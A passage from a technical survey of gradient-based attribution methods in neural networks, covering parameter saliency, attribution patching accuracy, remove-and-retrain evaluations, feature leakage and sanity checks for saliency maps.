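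For example, in a small regression problem, the true rule is y = x₁ + x₂, but x₂ is zero in every training example except (0, c). For a test point (0, t), ridge regression (linear regression with a penalty on squared weights) predicts tc²/(c² + λ). Training data attribution correctly gives all the credit for this prediction to (0, c), the one informative example. Splitting that credit among the inputs also shows that it all belongs to x₂.

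When a training image contains several objects, the map depends on the test image. In a training photograph of a person with a dog, the person's region had the most influence on a test image of a person, and the dog's region had the most influence on a test image of a dog. The method can also help explain errors. When a network mistook a sheep for a dog, the two most harmful training images were a dalmatian that looked like the sheep and a photograph of a dog and a sheep, in which the map highlighted the dog.

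The clearest advantage over saliency appeared in a test with a planted shortcut. Bacha and George trained a network to tell sheep from cows, after adding a red square to the training images of sheep. The network learned to rely on the square and often classified sheep without it as cows. Grad-CAM, a method that produces heat maps for image networks, highlighted the sheep in a misclassified test image. It couldn't highlight the square, because the test image didn't contain one. The most influential training images did contain the square, and their maps singled it out.

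An experiment on CIFAR-10 paired each of 50 test images with its 20 most helpful images from a set that the network hadn't trained on. For each pair, the researchers kept only some of the helpful image's pixels, replaced the rest with the average value of the data set, and took one training step on the result. The table gives the average change in the loss on the test image.

| Pixels kept | Highest-scoring pixels | Random pixels |
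|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.156 | −0.083 |
| 20% | −0.078 | +0.083 |
| 50% | −0.066 | −0.009 |
| 70% | −0.100 | −0.079 |
| 100% | −0.218 | −0.218 |

The highest-scoring pixels helped more than random ones, and the difference was statistically significant up to 60 per cent. Random pixels are a fairly weak comparison, since scattering them over an image destroys most shapes. The test also measures the pixels' effect in a single step on a trained network, not over a whole training run.

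The score is also an incomplete record of what drove learning, because the cosine ignores the lengths of the gradients. A training image that the network already fits almost perfectly can score as high as one that is still changing the weights. In a linear model with one output and no bias, each weight gradient is the error times the input, so the cosine between two gradients equals the cosine between the two inputs, with a sign that depends on the errors. The map can therefore show which features a training example and a test example share for the network, but it doesn't measure how much the network learned from those shared features.

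## Gradients at hidden units, attention heads and other internal parts

A hidden layer's inputs are the outputs of the previous layer, so the scores described so far also work inside a network. Let a be a hidden unit's output, or activation, and let f be the network's output. The activation gradient, ∂f/∂a, corresponds to the input gradient, and gradient times activation, a·∂f/∂a, corresponds to gradient times input. A unit's weight-gradient score combines the gradients of all the weights that feed into it.

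A first-layer unit's incoming weights form a row of W, whereas an input's weights form a column. For a single example, row k of the weight gradient is δₖ times the input vector. Every unit in the layer receives the same input vector, so the lengths of the gradient's rows rank the units by the size of their error signals. In the earlier example with x = (3, 0, 1) and δ = (0.5, −1), the rows have lengths 1.58 and 3.16.

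A filter in a convolutional network is a small set of weights that the network applies at every position in an image, so its gradient adds up the contributions from all positions. An attention head is a part of a transformer, the standard architecture for language models, that moves information between positions in the text. Its score combines the gradients of several weight matrices. A learned direction is a weighted combination of units. Its activation is the dot product of the direction, scaled to length 1, with the units' activations, and its gradient is the dot product of the same scaled direction with the units' activation gradients.

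Tracing a unit's score back to the inputs also requires the derivative of the unit's activation with respect to each input. Multiplying this derivative by the activation gradient gives the unit's share of the input gradient. In the example above, the loss gradient for input 3 is −1.5, the sum of 0.5 through the first unit and −2 through the second.

Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, split the output of a ReLU network differently, into terms that account for all of it. The output equals gradient times input, summed over the inputs, plus gradient times bias, summed over the biases. For the saturated function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, the input's term is 0, and the constant 1 at the front accounts for the entire output. In a convolutional network, each unit's bias term belongs to a position in the image, so the terms can form a map.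 However, they rescale the absolute values of the terms before adding them, so the finished map no longer sums to the output. A unit with zero bias also contributes nothing to the bias terms, even if the output depends heavily on it.

### Parameter saliency

Levin, Borgnia and colleagues (2021), in *Where do Models go Wrong?*, use weight gradients to find the filters responsible for an image classifier's mistakes. Their score, parameter saliency, takes three steps:

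1. Compute the loss gradient of every weight for the misclassified image, and take absolute values.
2. Average these values within each filter.
3. Subtract the filter's mean score over a validation set (images held out of training), and divide by its standard deviation over that set.

The misclassified image should also come from outside the training set, because a fully trained network has gradients close to zero on its training images.

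The third step, standardising, is necessary because some filters have large gradients for almost any image. In ResNet-50, filters in early layers scored higher on average than those in later layers. Levin and colleagues suggest this is because early filters detect edges and textures, which nearly every image contains, because early layers have fewer filters, and because the effects of those filters accumulate through the network. Suppose an early filter usually scores 10, with a standard deviation of 2, and a late filter usually scores 1, with a standard deviation of 0.2. If a misclassified image gives them scores of 11 and 2, the early filter has the higher score. After standardising, the scores are 0.5 and 5, which correctly identifies the late filter's score as the unusual one.

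To test the ranking, the researchers switched off filters in ResNet-50 for every image it had misclassified in the ImageNet validation set. Switching off the 100 highest-scoring filters reduced confidence in the wrong class by up to 30 per cent, compared with about 7 per cent for random filters. The share of mistakes corrected peaked at 12 per cent, with about 30 filters off, so most mistakes remained uncorrected. Switching off random filters also corrected some mistakes.

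The researchers also took a single gradient step on one misclassified image. Updating only 150 high-scoring filters, about 0.6 per cent of the total, corrected that image as often as updating the whole network did. This test favours a gradient-based score, because a gradient step reduces the loss most through weights with large gradients. Updating high-scoring filters also corrected more of the other misclassified images with similar saliency profiles than updating random filters did, which is better evidence for the score.

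To find the pixels involved, Levin and colleagues make a copy of the image's saliency profile and multiply the entries for the chosen filters by 100. They then differentiate the cosine distance between the two profiles with respect to the pixels:

```
s      = standardised filter scores for the image
target = s, with the chosen filters' entries × 100
map    = |derivative of cosine distance(s, target) with respect to the pixels|
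```

The map highlights the pixels that, if altered, would most change the chosen filters' share of the profile. In an image of a great white shark that ResNet-50 had classified as a killer whale, it highlighted a seal and a boat. Masking the seal alone didn't correct the mistake, but masking the most salient areas did. Pasting the highlighted region into 40 other pictures of great white sharks raised the probability of "killer whale" in 39 of them, by 3.75 per cent on average.

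Standardising makes filters comparable only if their scores follow distributions of the same shape. In *Understanding Parameter Saliency via Extreme Value Theory*, Wang and Sato (2023) point out that the method implicitly treats each filter's scores as normally distributed. If a filter often produces extreme scores, a value three standard deviations above its mean is less unusual than it would be under a normal distribution. They instead estimate each filter's probability of producing a score at least as large as the one observed, and rank the filters from lowest probability to highest.

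Their method sets a threshold at each filter's 90th percentile and fits a generalised Pareto distribution, a standard model of extreme values, to the scores above it. The probability of exceeding the threshold by x is then about

0.1 × (1 + βx/α)^(−1/β)

where α sets the scale and β sets how slowly the tail falls off. With α = 1 and x = 3, the probability is 0.016 for β = 0.5, but only 0.005 as β approaches zero.

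On ImageNet, the two rankings performed almost equally well when Wang and Sato switched off the top-ranked filters. The difference was larger when the test images came from a different source than the training images. In that case, the original score had a bias related to layer depth that could hide the responsible filters, and the revised score had less of this bias.

### Logging which text moves which neurons

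Parameter saliency is computed on a finished network. Another set of experiments recorded weight changes throughout training. The researchers trained small three-layer language models on Wikipedia text by stochastic gradient descent. Changes for whole batches had been too noisy to interpret, so they stored the change that each training example caused in every weight outside the embedding tables, which took about 880 gigabytes.

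At each step, the researchers kept the 1,000 largest weight changes. For each weight, they looked for words that were unusually common in the text that caused its changes. The flagged weights often belonged to the same neuron (another name for a hidden unit), so they grouped the weights by neuron. They then set each flagged neuron to zero and checked which predictions changed.

Text containing "war" repeatedly caused large changes in one neuron of the last layer. The researchers examined 232 cases in which the model predicted "war" either with or without that neuron. Removing the neuron changed the prediction in 56 per cent of them, typically from another word to "war", so the neuron seems to have helped suppress the word in those contexts. The size of the updates couldn't have shown this. A search through activations had missed the neuron, because its activations on "war" were not distinctive,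 but it did appear in the log of updates.

The evidence for a dedicated "war" neuron is weaker, because predictions of "film", which the log had not flagged for this neuron, changed just as often. A neuron flagged for sports terms changed only 14 per cent of the predictions involving "season". Of the 46 neurons that the method flagged, 23 had some connection to particular words, all of them in the last layer. The researchers couldn't interpret the changes in attention heads.

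They also caution that the method works in the neuron basis, treating each neuron separately, whereas a learned feature may be a direction across many neurons. If training moves 200 neurons equally to build such a direction, each moves by only 7 per cent of the total change's length, so a search for outliers would probably miss all of them.

### The product objection

A more basic objection to using gradients as a measure of contribution is that when weights are multiplied together, the smallest weight gets the largest gradient. Suppose a network's output is w₁w₂, with w₁ = 0.1 and w₂ = 10. The derivative with respect to each weight is the other weight, so the gradients are 10 and 0.1, and the smaller weight's gradient is 100 times as large. In a longer product, each weight's gradient is the output divided by that weight, so ranking by gradient still reverses the order of the weights' sizes.

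The two weights are equally necessary here, although the objection relies on the assumption that a larger weight should contribute more. Setting either one to zero reduces the output from 1 to 0. Weight times gradient equals this drop for both weights, with 0.1 × 10 = 1 for the first and 10 × 0.1 = 1 for the second.

The objection applies to raw gradient size as a measure of what the output depends on, but not as a measure of what training is about to change. If training needs to raise the output, a step with a learning rate of 0.001 raises w₁ by 0.01, which adds about 0.1 to the output. The same step raises w₂ by only 0.0001, which adds about 0.00001, so almost all of the change comes from the small weight, w₁.

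The relation between the two products is a case of a general law. In *Pruning neural networks without any data by iteratively conserving synaptic flow*, Tanaka, Yamins and colleagues (2020) prove that, at any hidden ReLU unit, the sum of weight times gradient over the incoming weights and bias equals the sum over the outgoing weights. The proof uses the rescaling described earlier, which multiplies the incoming weights and bias by c. The output doesn't depend on c, so its derivative with respect to c is zero. At c = 1, that derivative is the incoming sum minus the outgoing sum.

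Weight times gradient can't show which of two successive stages matters more, because their totals are equal by construction. In a simple fully connected network without biases, every layer has the same total, so a layer with 100,000 weights has one tenth the average score of a layer with 10,000, whatever the two layers do. Tanaka and colleagues found that pruning a network (deleting its lowest-scoring weights) in one pass with related scores can remove the largest layer entirely, after which the network can't train.

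The scores also don't add up to the effect of a joint removal. Removing both weights from the product costs 1, not 2.

### Gradient size against ablation in small transformers

*Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (Ye, 2026) tested how well the size of a part's weight gradients predicts the effect of removing that part. The networks were transformers with four layers, each with four attention heads and one MLP (a small fully connected network), for a total of 20 parts. Ye trained them to reverse or sort sequences of 3 to 7 whole numbers, then tested them on sequences of 8 to 11, choosing for each network a length at which it was sometimes but not always right.

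For each part, Ye took the length of the gradient vector for the weights that determine the part's output and divided it by the square root of the number of those weights. Ye then ablated each part by replacing its output with its average, and measured how much accuracy fell. A rank correlation of 1 would mean the two measures put the parts in the same order, and 0 would mean the orders were unrelated.

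In the table, a part counts as overrated if it ranks at least six places higher by gradient than by ablation, and underrated if it ranks at least six places lower.

| | Reversing | Sorting |
|---|---|---|
| Networks, each from a different random start | 9 | 10 |
| Average rank correlation | 0.72 | 0.27 |
| Range across networks | 0.59 to 0.82 | −0.18 to 0.64 |
| Accuracy lost by removing the two most overrated parts | 10.1 points | 25.4 points |
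| Accuracy lost by removing the two most underrated parts | 36.4 points | 13.9 points |

Replacing outputs with zero instead of their average gave similar correlations, 0.73 and 0.34. On reversing, removing the underrated parts did much more damage than removing the overrated ones, as expected. On sorting, removing the two overrated parts did more damage, although each had seemed unimportant when removed alone.

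Ye attributes this to redundancy. Removing overrated parts one at a time from the sorting networks lowered accuracy by 3.1 points on average, but removing them together lowered it by 43.8. Ye describes this as a 14-fold difference, but it compares removing one part with removing several. On average, 3.5 heads per network met the threshold for being overrated, so their separate effects would add up to a loss of about 11 points. The joint loss is about four times that, which is still strong evidence that the parts can stand in for one another.

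Suppose two parts each add 1 to a total, and the answer is right if the total exceeds 0.5 and wrong otherwise. The gradient of the total with respect to each part's output is 1. Removing either part leaves a total of 1 and doesn't change the answer, but removing both makes it wrong. Ablating one part at a time therefore makes each look dispensable, as with duplicated inputs. This may explain some of the low correlation on sorting, so a fair test should also remove groups of parts.

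Layer position is a confounder. On the sorting task, the average gradient size of the attention heads was 0.139, 0.172, 0.093 and 0.052 from the first layer to the last. Most overrated heads were in the second layer and most underrated heads were in the last, so part of the mismatch could reflect a head's layer rather than its function. Position can't be the whole explanation, because gradients also shrank towards the last layer in the reversing networks, where the two rankings agreed well. Comparing parts only within the same layer would remove the effect of position.

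The networks are also tiny, and Ye trained them from scratch on artificial tasks. Ye argues that the problem should be worse in larger models, where circuits are more complex, but did not test this. The gradients are also harder to interpret because they were computed on longer sequences than the networks had trained on. Large gradients on those sequences show which weights would change if training continued on them, whereas ablation shows which parts the network already relies on.

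### Estimating ablations in larger language models

Researchers who study larger language models usually estimate the effect of an ablation from activations and their gradients, not from weight gradients. In activation patching, they run a model on two prompts that differ in one respect, such as the order of two names. They replace one part's activation on the first prompt with its activation on the second, rerun the later layers and measure how the output changes. This requires a separate run for every part. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from one backward pass:

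```
a    = the part's activation on the first prompt
a2   = its activation on the second prompt
g    = gradient of the output with respect to a
estimated effect = sum of (a2 − a) × g
```

With a2 = 0, this is minus gradient times activation, the estimated effect of setting the part to zero.

The estimate's accuracy varies widely. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) compared the estimate with real patching on 100 prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the model should answer "Mary". The table gives the correlation between estimated and measured effects for three places in the model. The residual stream is the running total to which every layer adds its output.

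| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.75 | 0.98 | 0.20 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.01 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.39 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23 | 0.40 | 0.47 |

RelP changes the backward pass to treat certain nonlinear factors as constants. This raised the correlation for GPT-2 Large's MLP outputs from 0.01 to 0.96. For Qwen2-7B, the correlations rose only to between 0.55 and 0.62.

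*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) reports that removing LayerNorm from GPT-2 Small did not make estimates for the residual stream more accurate. LayerNorm, which rescales a layer's activations to a standard size, had been a suspected cause of the errors.

*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) traces most of attribution patching's error to how the rest of the network responds nonlinearly to the patch. If the output is a² and a changes from 1 to 3, the true effect is 8. The gradient at a = 1 is 2, and multiplying it by the change of 2 gives an estimate of 4. Adding half the second derivative times the squared change, ½ × 2 × 2² = 4, gives exactly 8. In a network, the second derivative has to include the effects of every later layer. Correcting only for the curvature of the patched neuron's own activation function made the estimates worse than no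 correction.

Across 14 combinations of model and task, Zhang and Wang measured the average error on the five parts with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. Attribution patching had errors from 7 to 69 per cent. Applying the correction in five small steps reduced the error from 19.8 to 3.5 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B on the name task, but only from 60.8 to 56.9 per cent for Gemma-2-9B on recalling facts. In Pythia-410M, a single large step overshot and raised the error from 22 to 47 per cent.

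Such errors can change which parts a researcher investigates. One attention head in GPT-2 ranked 7th by real patching but 27th by the estimate. Zhang and Wang suggest flagging an estimate as doubtful when the second-order correction is more than 0.3 times the size of the original estimate. For this head, the correction was 1.32 times the size of the estimate and moved the head up to 12th.

Estimates that are accurate for one model can be poor for another. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) tested two models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. The correlation between estimated and measured effects was 0.946 for GR00T N1.7 but 0.089 for π0.5. When the researchers reversed directions in the instructions, such as "left" and "right", the estimates for π0.5 had the wrong sign in several layers.

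Measuring some effects directly is therefore safer. *Weight Patching* (2026), which studies the effect of transferring weights between models, recommends screening with gradient estimates and confirming the results with exact interventions. Its gradient estimates took seconds for all the attention heads, while the exact method took hundreds or thousands of seconds.

The direct measurements can also correct the estimates that remain. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, do this for individual neurons with a budget of 256 measurements per layer:

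1. Sort the neurons by the size of their estimated effects and divide them into eight equal groups.
2. Measure a random sample from every group.
3. Use the rest of the budget to measure the neurons with the largest estimates.
4. Add the median error of the random sample to every estimate that remains unmeasured.

On models with 9 to 32 billion parameters, this reduced the average error by 11 to 26 per cent compared with using the same computing time only on the largest estimates. The sample has to be random. When Zhang and colleagues instead took the median error from the neurons with the largest estimates, the correction made the results worse in eight of nine settings.

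## Checking a ranking by removing inputs and retraining

Exact interventions can check a ranking of inputs as well as a ranking of neurons. Which intervention to use depends on the question behind the ranking:

- Does the trained model depend on the input? Replace the input with its mean in every example, leave the weights alone and measure how much the loss rises.
- Could a model do without it? Delete the input from the data, train a new network from scratch and compare the losses.
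- What part does it play in learning? Retrain without it, and log the gradients and movements of the other inputs' weights to find out what the network learns instead.

The three tests can disagree when inputs are redundant. For example, when the linear model with target y = 2x₁ has an exact copy of x₁ as its second input, training from zero weights gives each input a weight of 1. Setting x₁ to zero in the trained model halves the output and raises the loss from 0 to 0.5. Retraining without x₁ gives the copy a weight of 2 and returns the loss to 0. In the log for this second run, the copy's weight moves twice as far as before, and the error takes twice as long to shrink. So the trained model depends on x₁, but a retrained model can fit the target without it, and x₁ accounted for half of the learning when it was present.

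A weight-gradient score predicts only the effect of the next training step, so testing it doesn't require a new network. You can save a checkpoint and take the same step from it twice, once normally and once with the input's column of weights held fixed. In the original model, where x₂ is irrelevant, a step from (0, 0) with a learning rate of 0.1 lowers the loss from 2 to 1.62. Holding w₁ fixed prevents the whole reduction, and holding w₂ fixed makes no difference. The learning rate times the squared gradient predicts a reduction of 0.4, close to the actual 0.38.

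### Remove-and-retrain

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, turned the second test into a way of comparing attribution methods, called remove-and-retrain (ROAR). It has five steps:

1. Train a network and score every pixel of every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the highest-scoring 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent of pixels with the data set's average colour.
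3. Train five new networks from scratch on each modified data set.
4. Measure their accuracy on test images modified in the same way. A better ranking makes accuracy fall faster.
5. Repeat the procedure with two rankings that ignore the model, a random one and one from a Sobel filter, which marks edges.

Without retraining, a network may fail on images with missing pixels simply because it has never seen such images. When Hooker and colleagues removed a random 90 per cent of the pixels from ImageNet photographs, the original network's accuracy fell from 76.68 to 0.5 per cent, but retrained networks reached 63.53 per cent.

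Plain input gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation (which discards negative gradients at each ReLU) did no better than the random ranking on three image collections, and usually did worse. SmoothGrad didn't help. The variants SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the noisy gradients before averaging them, and VarGrad, which takes their variance, did far better than random. Squaring the plain scores without averaging also made them slightly better than random. Squaring doesn't change the order of scores by absolute size, so part of the poor result may come from the scores' signs or from how the researchers combined colour channels.

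Hooker and colleagues also tested ROAR on artificial data with 16 inputs. Four contained a weak signal that determined the label, and all 16 contained the same strong noise in different amounts. The researchers removed the 12 signal-free inputs first, which they considered the worst possible ranking. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, but with retraining it didn't fall until those 12 inputs were gone. This is probably because the 12 inputs are suppressors, which the original model uses to subtract the shared noise, while a retrained model can cancel that noise using the four informative inputs alone. If so, both results are correct, because the original model depends on the 12 inputs but a retrained model can predict the label without them.

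If accuracy falls after retraining, the removed inputs very likely carried information that the original model used. A lack of change is harder to interpret, since the inputs may have been either useless or redundant. Ismail, Feizi and Corrada Bravo (2021), in *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training*, compared removal tests on handwritten digits, where a black background pixel can serve as a neutral replacement. ROAR and replacement with the mean value both gave different results from replacement with black. They conclude that removal tests may be unreliable when no neutral value is known. The mismatch with ROAR is less worrying because replacing pixels in a fixed model tests something different from retraining a new one.

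### When the pattern of removal carries information

A more serious objection is that the removed area can itself reveal the answer. Suppose a network has to decide whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A good attribution method marks the object, so ROAR blanks it out, and the retrained network can still get the answer from the position of the blank. Accuracy stays high, so the good method scores poorly.

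Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, measured how much the removal masks reveal about the class. They trained a network on the masks alone, which show where pixels are missing but contain no pixel values. On CIFAR-10, it reached almost 80 per cent accuracy with one method's masks, compared with 85 per cent for a network that saw the full images. A random mask can't leak the class, so leakage may be part of the reason that gradient methods did worse than random in the experiments by Hooker and colleagues.

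Their remedy, remove-and-debias (ROAD), makes the removed pixels hard to detect by replacing each one with a weighted average of its eight neighbours plus a little noise. The four direct neighbours get a weight of 1/6 each and the four diagonal ones 1/12. Where neighbouring pixels are also missing, ROAD solves for all the missing values together.

ROAD's fill made the results more consistent. Rong and colleagues ranked eight attribution methods by removing the most important pixels first, and again by removing the least important first. The two rankings were uncorrelated (−0.01) with a constant fill value but had a correlation of 0.61 with ROAD's fill. Rankings with and without retraining also agreed closely, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.94 for the two removal orders, so they dropped the retraining. This cut the time to evaluate one method from 3,903 seconds to 33.

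ROAD does not remove every bias. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023, revised for a 2026 workshop), Song, Cha and Seo show that blurring an attribution map usually improves its score, even though blurring uses only the map and so can't add information about the model. Blurring lowered accuracy in 76 of 81 comparisons under ROAR and 78 of 81 under ROAD, and both methods count lower accuracy as an improvement. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had already found that smoothing its own maps brought their ROAR results up to those of methods with smoother maps, which is a sign of the same bias.

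This is probably because a blurred map removes pixels in clumps, and scattered pixels are easier to reconstruct from their neighbours. Song and colleagues randomly removed either scattered pixels or a single rectangle from photographs of birds. With half of the area missing, accuracy was 71 per cent for scattered pixels and 28 per cent for the rectangle. With 90 per cent missing, it was 62 and 5 per cent. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad tended to remove whole objects, so the shape of the masks may partly explain why those methods did well.

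Song and colleagues also give a two-input example in which a ranking gets a better ROAR result by ignoring the model. Both inputs are coin flips, and the label equals the first. If half the maps rank the first input on top and half the second, removing the top input often leaves the label readable. If every map is replaced with one that ranks the first input on top, removing that input destroys all information about the label. This is a perfect ROAR result, although the new maps don't depend on the model. ROAR therefore measures how much information about the label is lost from the data, and only indirectly what the model used.

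For images, a mask of the same shape in an unrelated place, such as the map from a different image, is a fairer control than random pixels. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) uses ROAD and also tests whether its maps locate the object in the picture. The location tests don't require removing anything, but they are informative only if the network uses the object, and it may have learned a shortcut in the background instead.

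Weight-gradient scores are less prone to these problems because they give a single ranking for the whole data set. Every example loses the same inputs, so the pattern of removal can't reveal the class. The clumping effect remains for images, but for tabular data, deleting columns and retraining is a sound test of whether the remaining columns are enough for the task.

### Comparing the top of a ranking with the bottom

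ROAR removes only the highest-ranked inputs. In *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, Shah, Jain and Netrapalli compare both ends of the ranking with a measure called DiffROAR:

DiffROAR at k = accuracy with only the top k per cent of pixels − accuracy with only the bottom k per cent

Each accuracy comes from a network trained from scratch on images with all other pixels set to zero. A positive value means that the higher-ranked pixels predict the class better, a negative value means that the lower-ranked pixels do, and a random ranking averages zero.

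For ordinary networks, input gradients gave positive DiffROAR values for a fully connected network on photographs of house numbers, but did no better than a random ranking on FashionMNIST. For ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18 on a ten-class version of ImageNet, DiffROAR was negative whenever k was below about 40 per cent, meaning that the pixels with the largest gradients were worse predictors than those with the smallest.

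Adversarial training changed this. It trains a network on examples shifted slightly in the direction that raises the loss most, so that small changes to an input no longer alter the output much. Input gradients from these networks gave positive values on all four data sets, and larger shifts during training raised the values further. On CIFAR-10 with k at 20 per cent, three other architectures scored roughly −5, 2 and 1 per cent after ordinary training and about 15 per cent after adversarial training. Input gradients from ordinary networks therefore fail this check often, but not always, and the size of the failure depends on the architecture.

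Using the gradient of the loss instead of the output gave similar results, as did changing the learning rate, momentum or weight decay during retraining. Shah and colleagues also filled the missing pixels with random noise instead of zeros and found no difference. That doesn't rule out leakage through the masks, because a network can probably recognise noise-filled pixels too. Subtracting one accuracy from the other removes the leak only if both masks leak equally. DiffROAR can't distinguish between rankings when every input carries the same information, as when all inputs are positive for one class and negative for the other.

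These experiments tested input gradients, but DiffROAR itself works for any ranking, including one from weight gradients.

### An uninformative block that gradients still highlight

Shah and colleagues built a data set, BlockMNIST, in which they knew which pixels mattered, so they did not have to depend on retrained networks. Each image has two blocks, one above the other. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class. The other contains the same pattern of lines in every image, so it gives no information about the class. The digit appears at the top or the bottom at random.

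Ordinary networks classified 99.99 per cent of test images correctly. Blanking out the uninformative block left almost every prediction unchanged, so the networks relied on the digit. Their input gradients still highlighted both blocks. After adversarial training, the gradients highlighted only the digit.

The researchers attribute this to feature leakage, meaning that the gradient for one image also marks places where the digit appears in other images. They tested the idea by putting the digit at the top of every image. Gradients from ordinary networks then highlighted only the top block. The gradients before and after training were uncorrelated, which did not fit the rival explanation that gradients retain patterns from the random initial weights.

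Integrated gradients, SmoothGrad, guided backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation (which passes the output's score back through the network in shares) also leaked. Occlusion, which blanks one small patch at a time, leaked too. It measures changes in a class's score, and a score can change without changing the predicted class.

A simplified version shows the mechanism. Suppose there are ten inputs, and in each example exactly one of the first five equals the label, +1 or −1. All the others are zero. The model

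f(x) = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅

classifies every example correctly. If x₂ contains the signal, the gradient is still 1 for all five inputs and 0 for the remaining five. The gradient identifies where a signal could be, but not where it is in this example.

A nonlinear network could have gradients that single out the right input, so leakage is not inevitable. Shah and colleagues study a network with one hidden ReLU layer whose width grows without limit. Earlier work had shown that if gradient descent on such a network converges, it reaches a classifier that maximizes the smallest margin over all examples. Shah and colleagues prove that, when the noise is small enough, one such classifier has an input gradient of the same size at every possible signal position and zero elsewhere. The theorem does not show that training always finds this classifier. In an experiment with 10,000 hidden units, ordinary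 training produced equal gradients at the five positions, while adversarial training produced gradients that picked out the right one.

Drawing part of a digit in the uninformative block might well change the output, and the input gradient correctly measures that sensitivity. Leakage becomes misleading when someone reads the map as a list of the pixels that produced this prediction. Multiplying the gradient by the input would fix the problem in the ten-input example, where the unused inputs are zero, but not in BlockMNIST, where the uninformative block contains lines.

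Feature leakage does not affect a weight-gradient ranking in the same way, because that ranking describes the whole data set rather than individual examples. In the ten-input case, a linear model with zero weights and logistic loss has a mean weight gradient of size 0.1 for each of the first five inputs and 0 for the others. This ranking is correct for the data set as a whole, since each of the first five inputs contains the signal in a fifth of the examples.

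In *Is Saliency Really Captured by Gradient?*, Yasin, Hare and Marcu (2024) argue that sensitivity and importance are different, and find in experiments that input gradients don't necessarily pick out the important features. BlockMNIST's empty block is an example of sensitivity without importance, and a saturated input is the reverse. Their criticism concerns input gradients, not weight gradients.

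### Randomising the weights or the labels

An attribution map can look convincing even if it has little to do with the model. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two tests for this:

1. Replace the trained weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and working down, and compare the maps before and after.
2. Train a second network on shuffled labels until it has memorised them, and compare its maps with those of the original network.

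If a map hardly changes, it doesn't depend on what the network learned (first test) or on the relation between inputs and labels (second test).

Plain input gradients changed substantially in both tests. Guided backpropagation barely changed when the weights became random, and its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no model. For integrated gradients and gradient times input, the signed scores lost all correlation with the originals as soon as the top layers were random, but the sizes of the scores stayed similar and the outline of the object remained visible. Both methods multiply gradients by the input, so features of the image appear in the map regardless of the gradient.

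*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) objects that the test's outcome depends on the data. If an image contains only one object, almost any map will highlight it, whether or not the weights are random. The paper used images that combined two objects, such as a digit and a shape, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation and plain gradients then both passed the test. A method can therefore fail the original test because the task is too easy.

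The tests are still used. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) randomises its network layer by layer, finds little similarity between the maps before and after, and takes this as a sign that the maps highlight what the model sees. That conclusion is too strong, because passing the tests shows only that a map depends on the weights. Plain gradients pass both tests and still highlight the empty block in BlockMNIST.

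Both tests need some adjustment for weight gradients. A weight-gradient score from a single example would fail them because it ranks features only by their input values. But a score averaged over examples can be most informative at the start of training, so random weights are not a reason to reject it.

Shuffling the labels is a better test, and near the start of training it doesn't require a second network. In the linear model at (0, 0), shuffling the labels of 100 examples changes the mean gradient for w₁ from −2 to a random number with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of about 0.2. Repeating the shuffle gives the range where a useless input's score should fall. The average size of the single-example gradients stays at 2 for both inputs after any shuffle, so a ranking based on average sizes fails this test.

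The shortcut works only while the output is roughly constant. At (1, 0), the mean gradient for w₁ with shuffled labels is about +1, because training on those labels would shrink the existing weight. At later checkpoints, the comparison requires a network that has trained on shuffled labels from the beginning.

### What a complete attribution cannot reveal

Integrated gradients and SHAP have appealing mathematical properties, but Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that these properties don't make them reliable guides to how a model responds to changes. Their main theorem has four premises:

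- The attribution method is complete: its scores add up to the change in output from the baseline.
- It is linear. If the model is a sum of separate functions of single inputs, each input's score depends only on its own function.
- The baseline includes values outside the range of changes in question.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine any chosen behaviour inside that range with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size can do this for piecewise linear behaviour.

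Consider three models with one input: f(x) = |x − 1| − 1, f(x) = 1 − |x − 1| and f(x) = 0. Let the example be x = 2 and the baseline 0. All three models output 0 at both points, so completeness requires the input's score to be 0 in each. Yet a small increase in x from 2 raises the first model's output, lowers the second's and leaves the third's unchanged. If a model with several inputs is a sum of separate functions of each input, linearity lets each function be treated as a one-input case.

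Bilodeau and colleagues prove that any score is compatible with any local behaviour. Someone who sees only the score can't guarantee doing better than random guessing at whether raising an input would raise the output, or whether small changes to the input would affect the output at all.

The theorem does not apply to plain input gradients when the input changes are sufficiently small. In the example, the gradients are 1, −1 and 0, so they distinguish all three models. This is not guaranteed for larger changes, because the function's slope may change.

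The theorem concerns the worst case, which might not arise in trained networks, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested networks trained on eight standard data sets. They varied one input at a time by up to 10 per cent of its range, recorded how the output changed, and checked whether the scores predicted the change. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME could do better on simple tabular data, but on images no method did much better than guessing. The researchers recommend defining the question precisely and then answering it directly by running the model many times on altered inputs.

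The theorem does not cover weight-gradient scores, because they don't divide an output among the inputs. But they are no better for this purpose, since they can be zero for an input the network has already learned.

### Planting inputs with known importance

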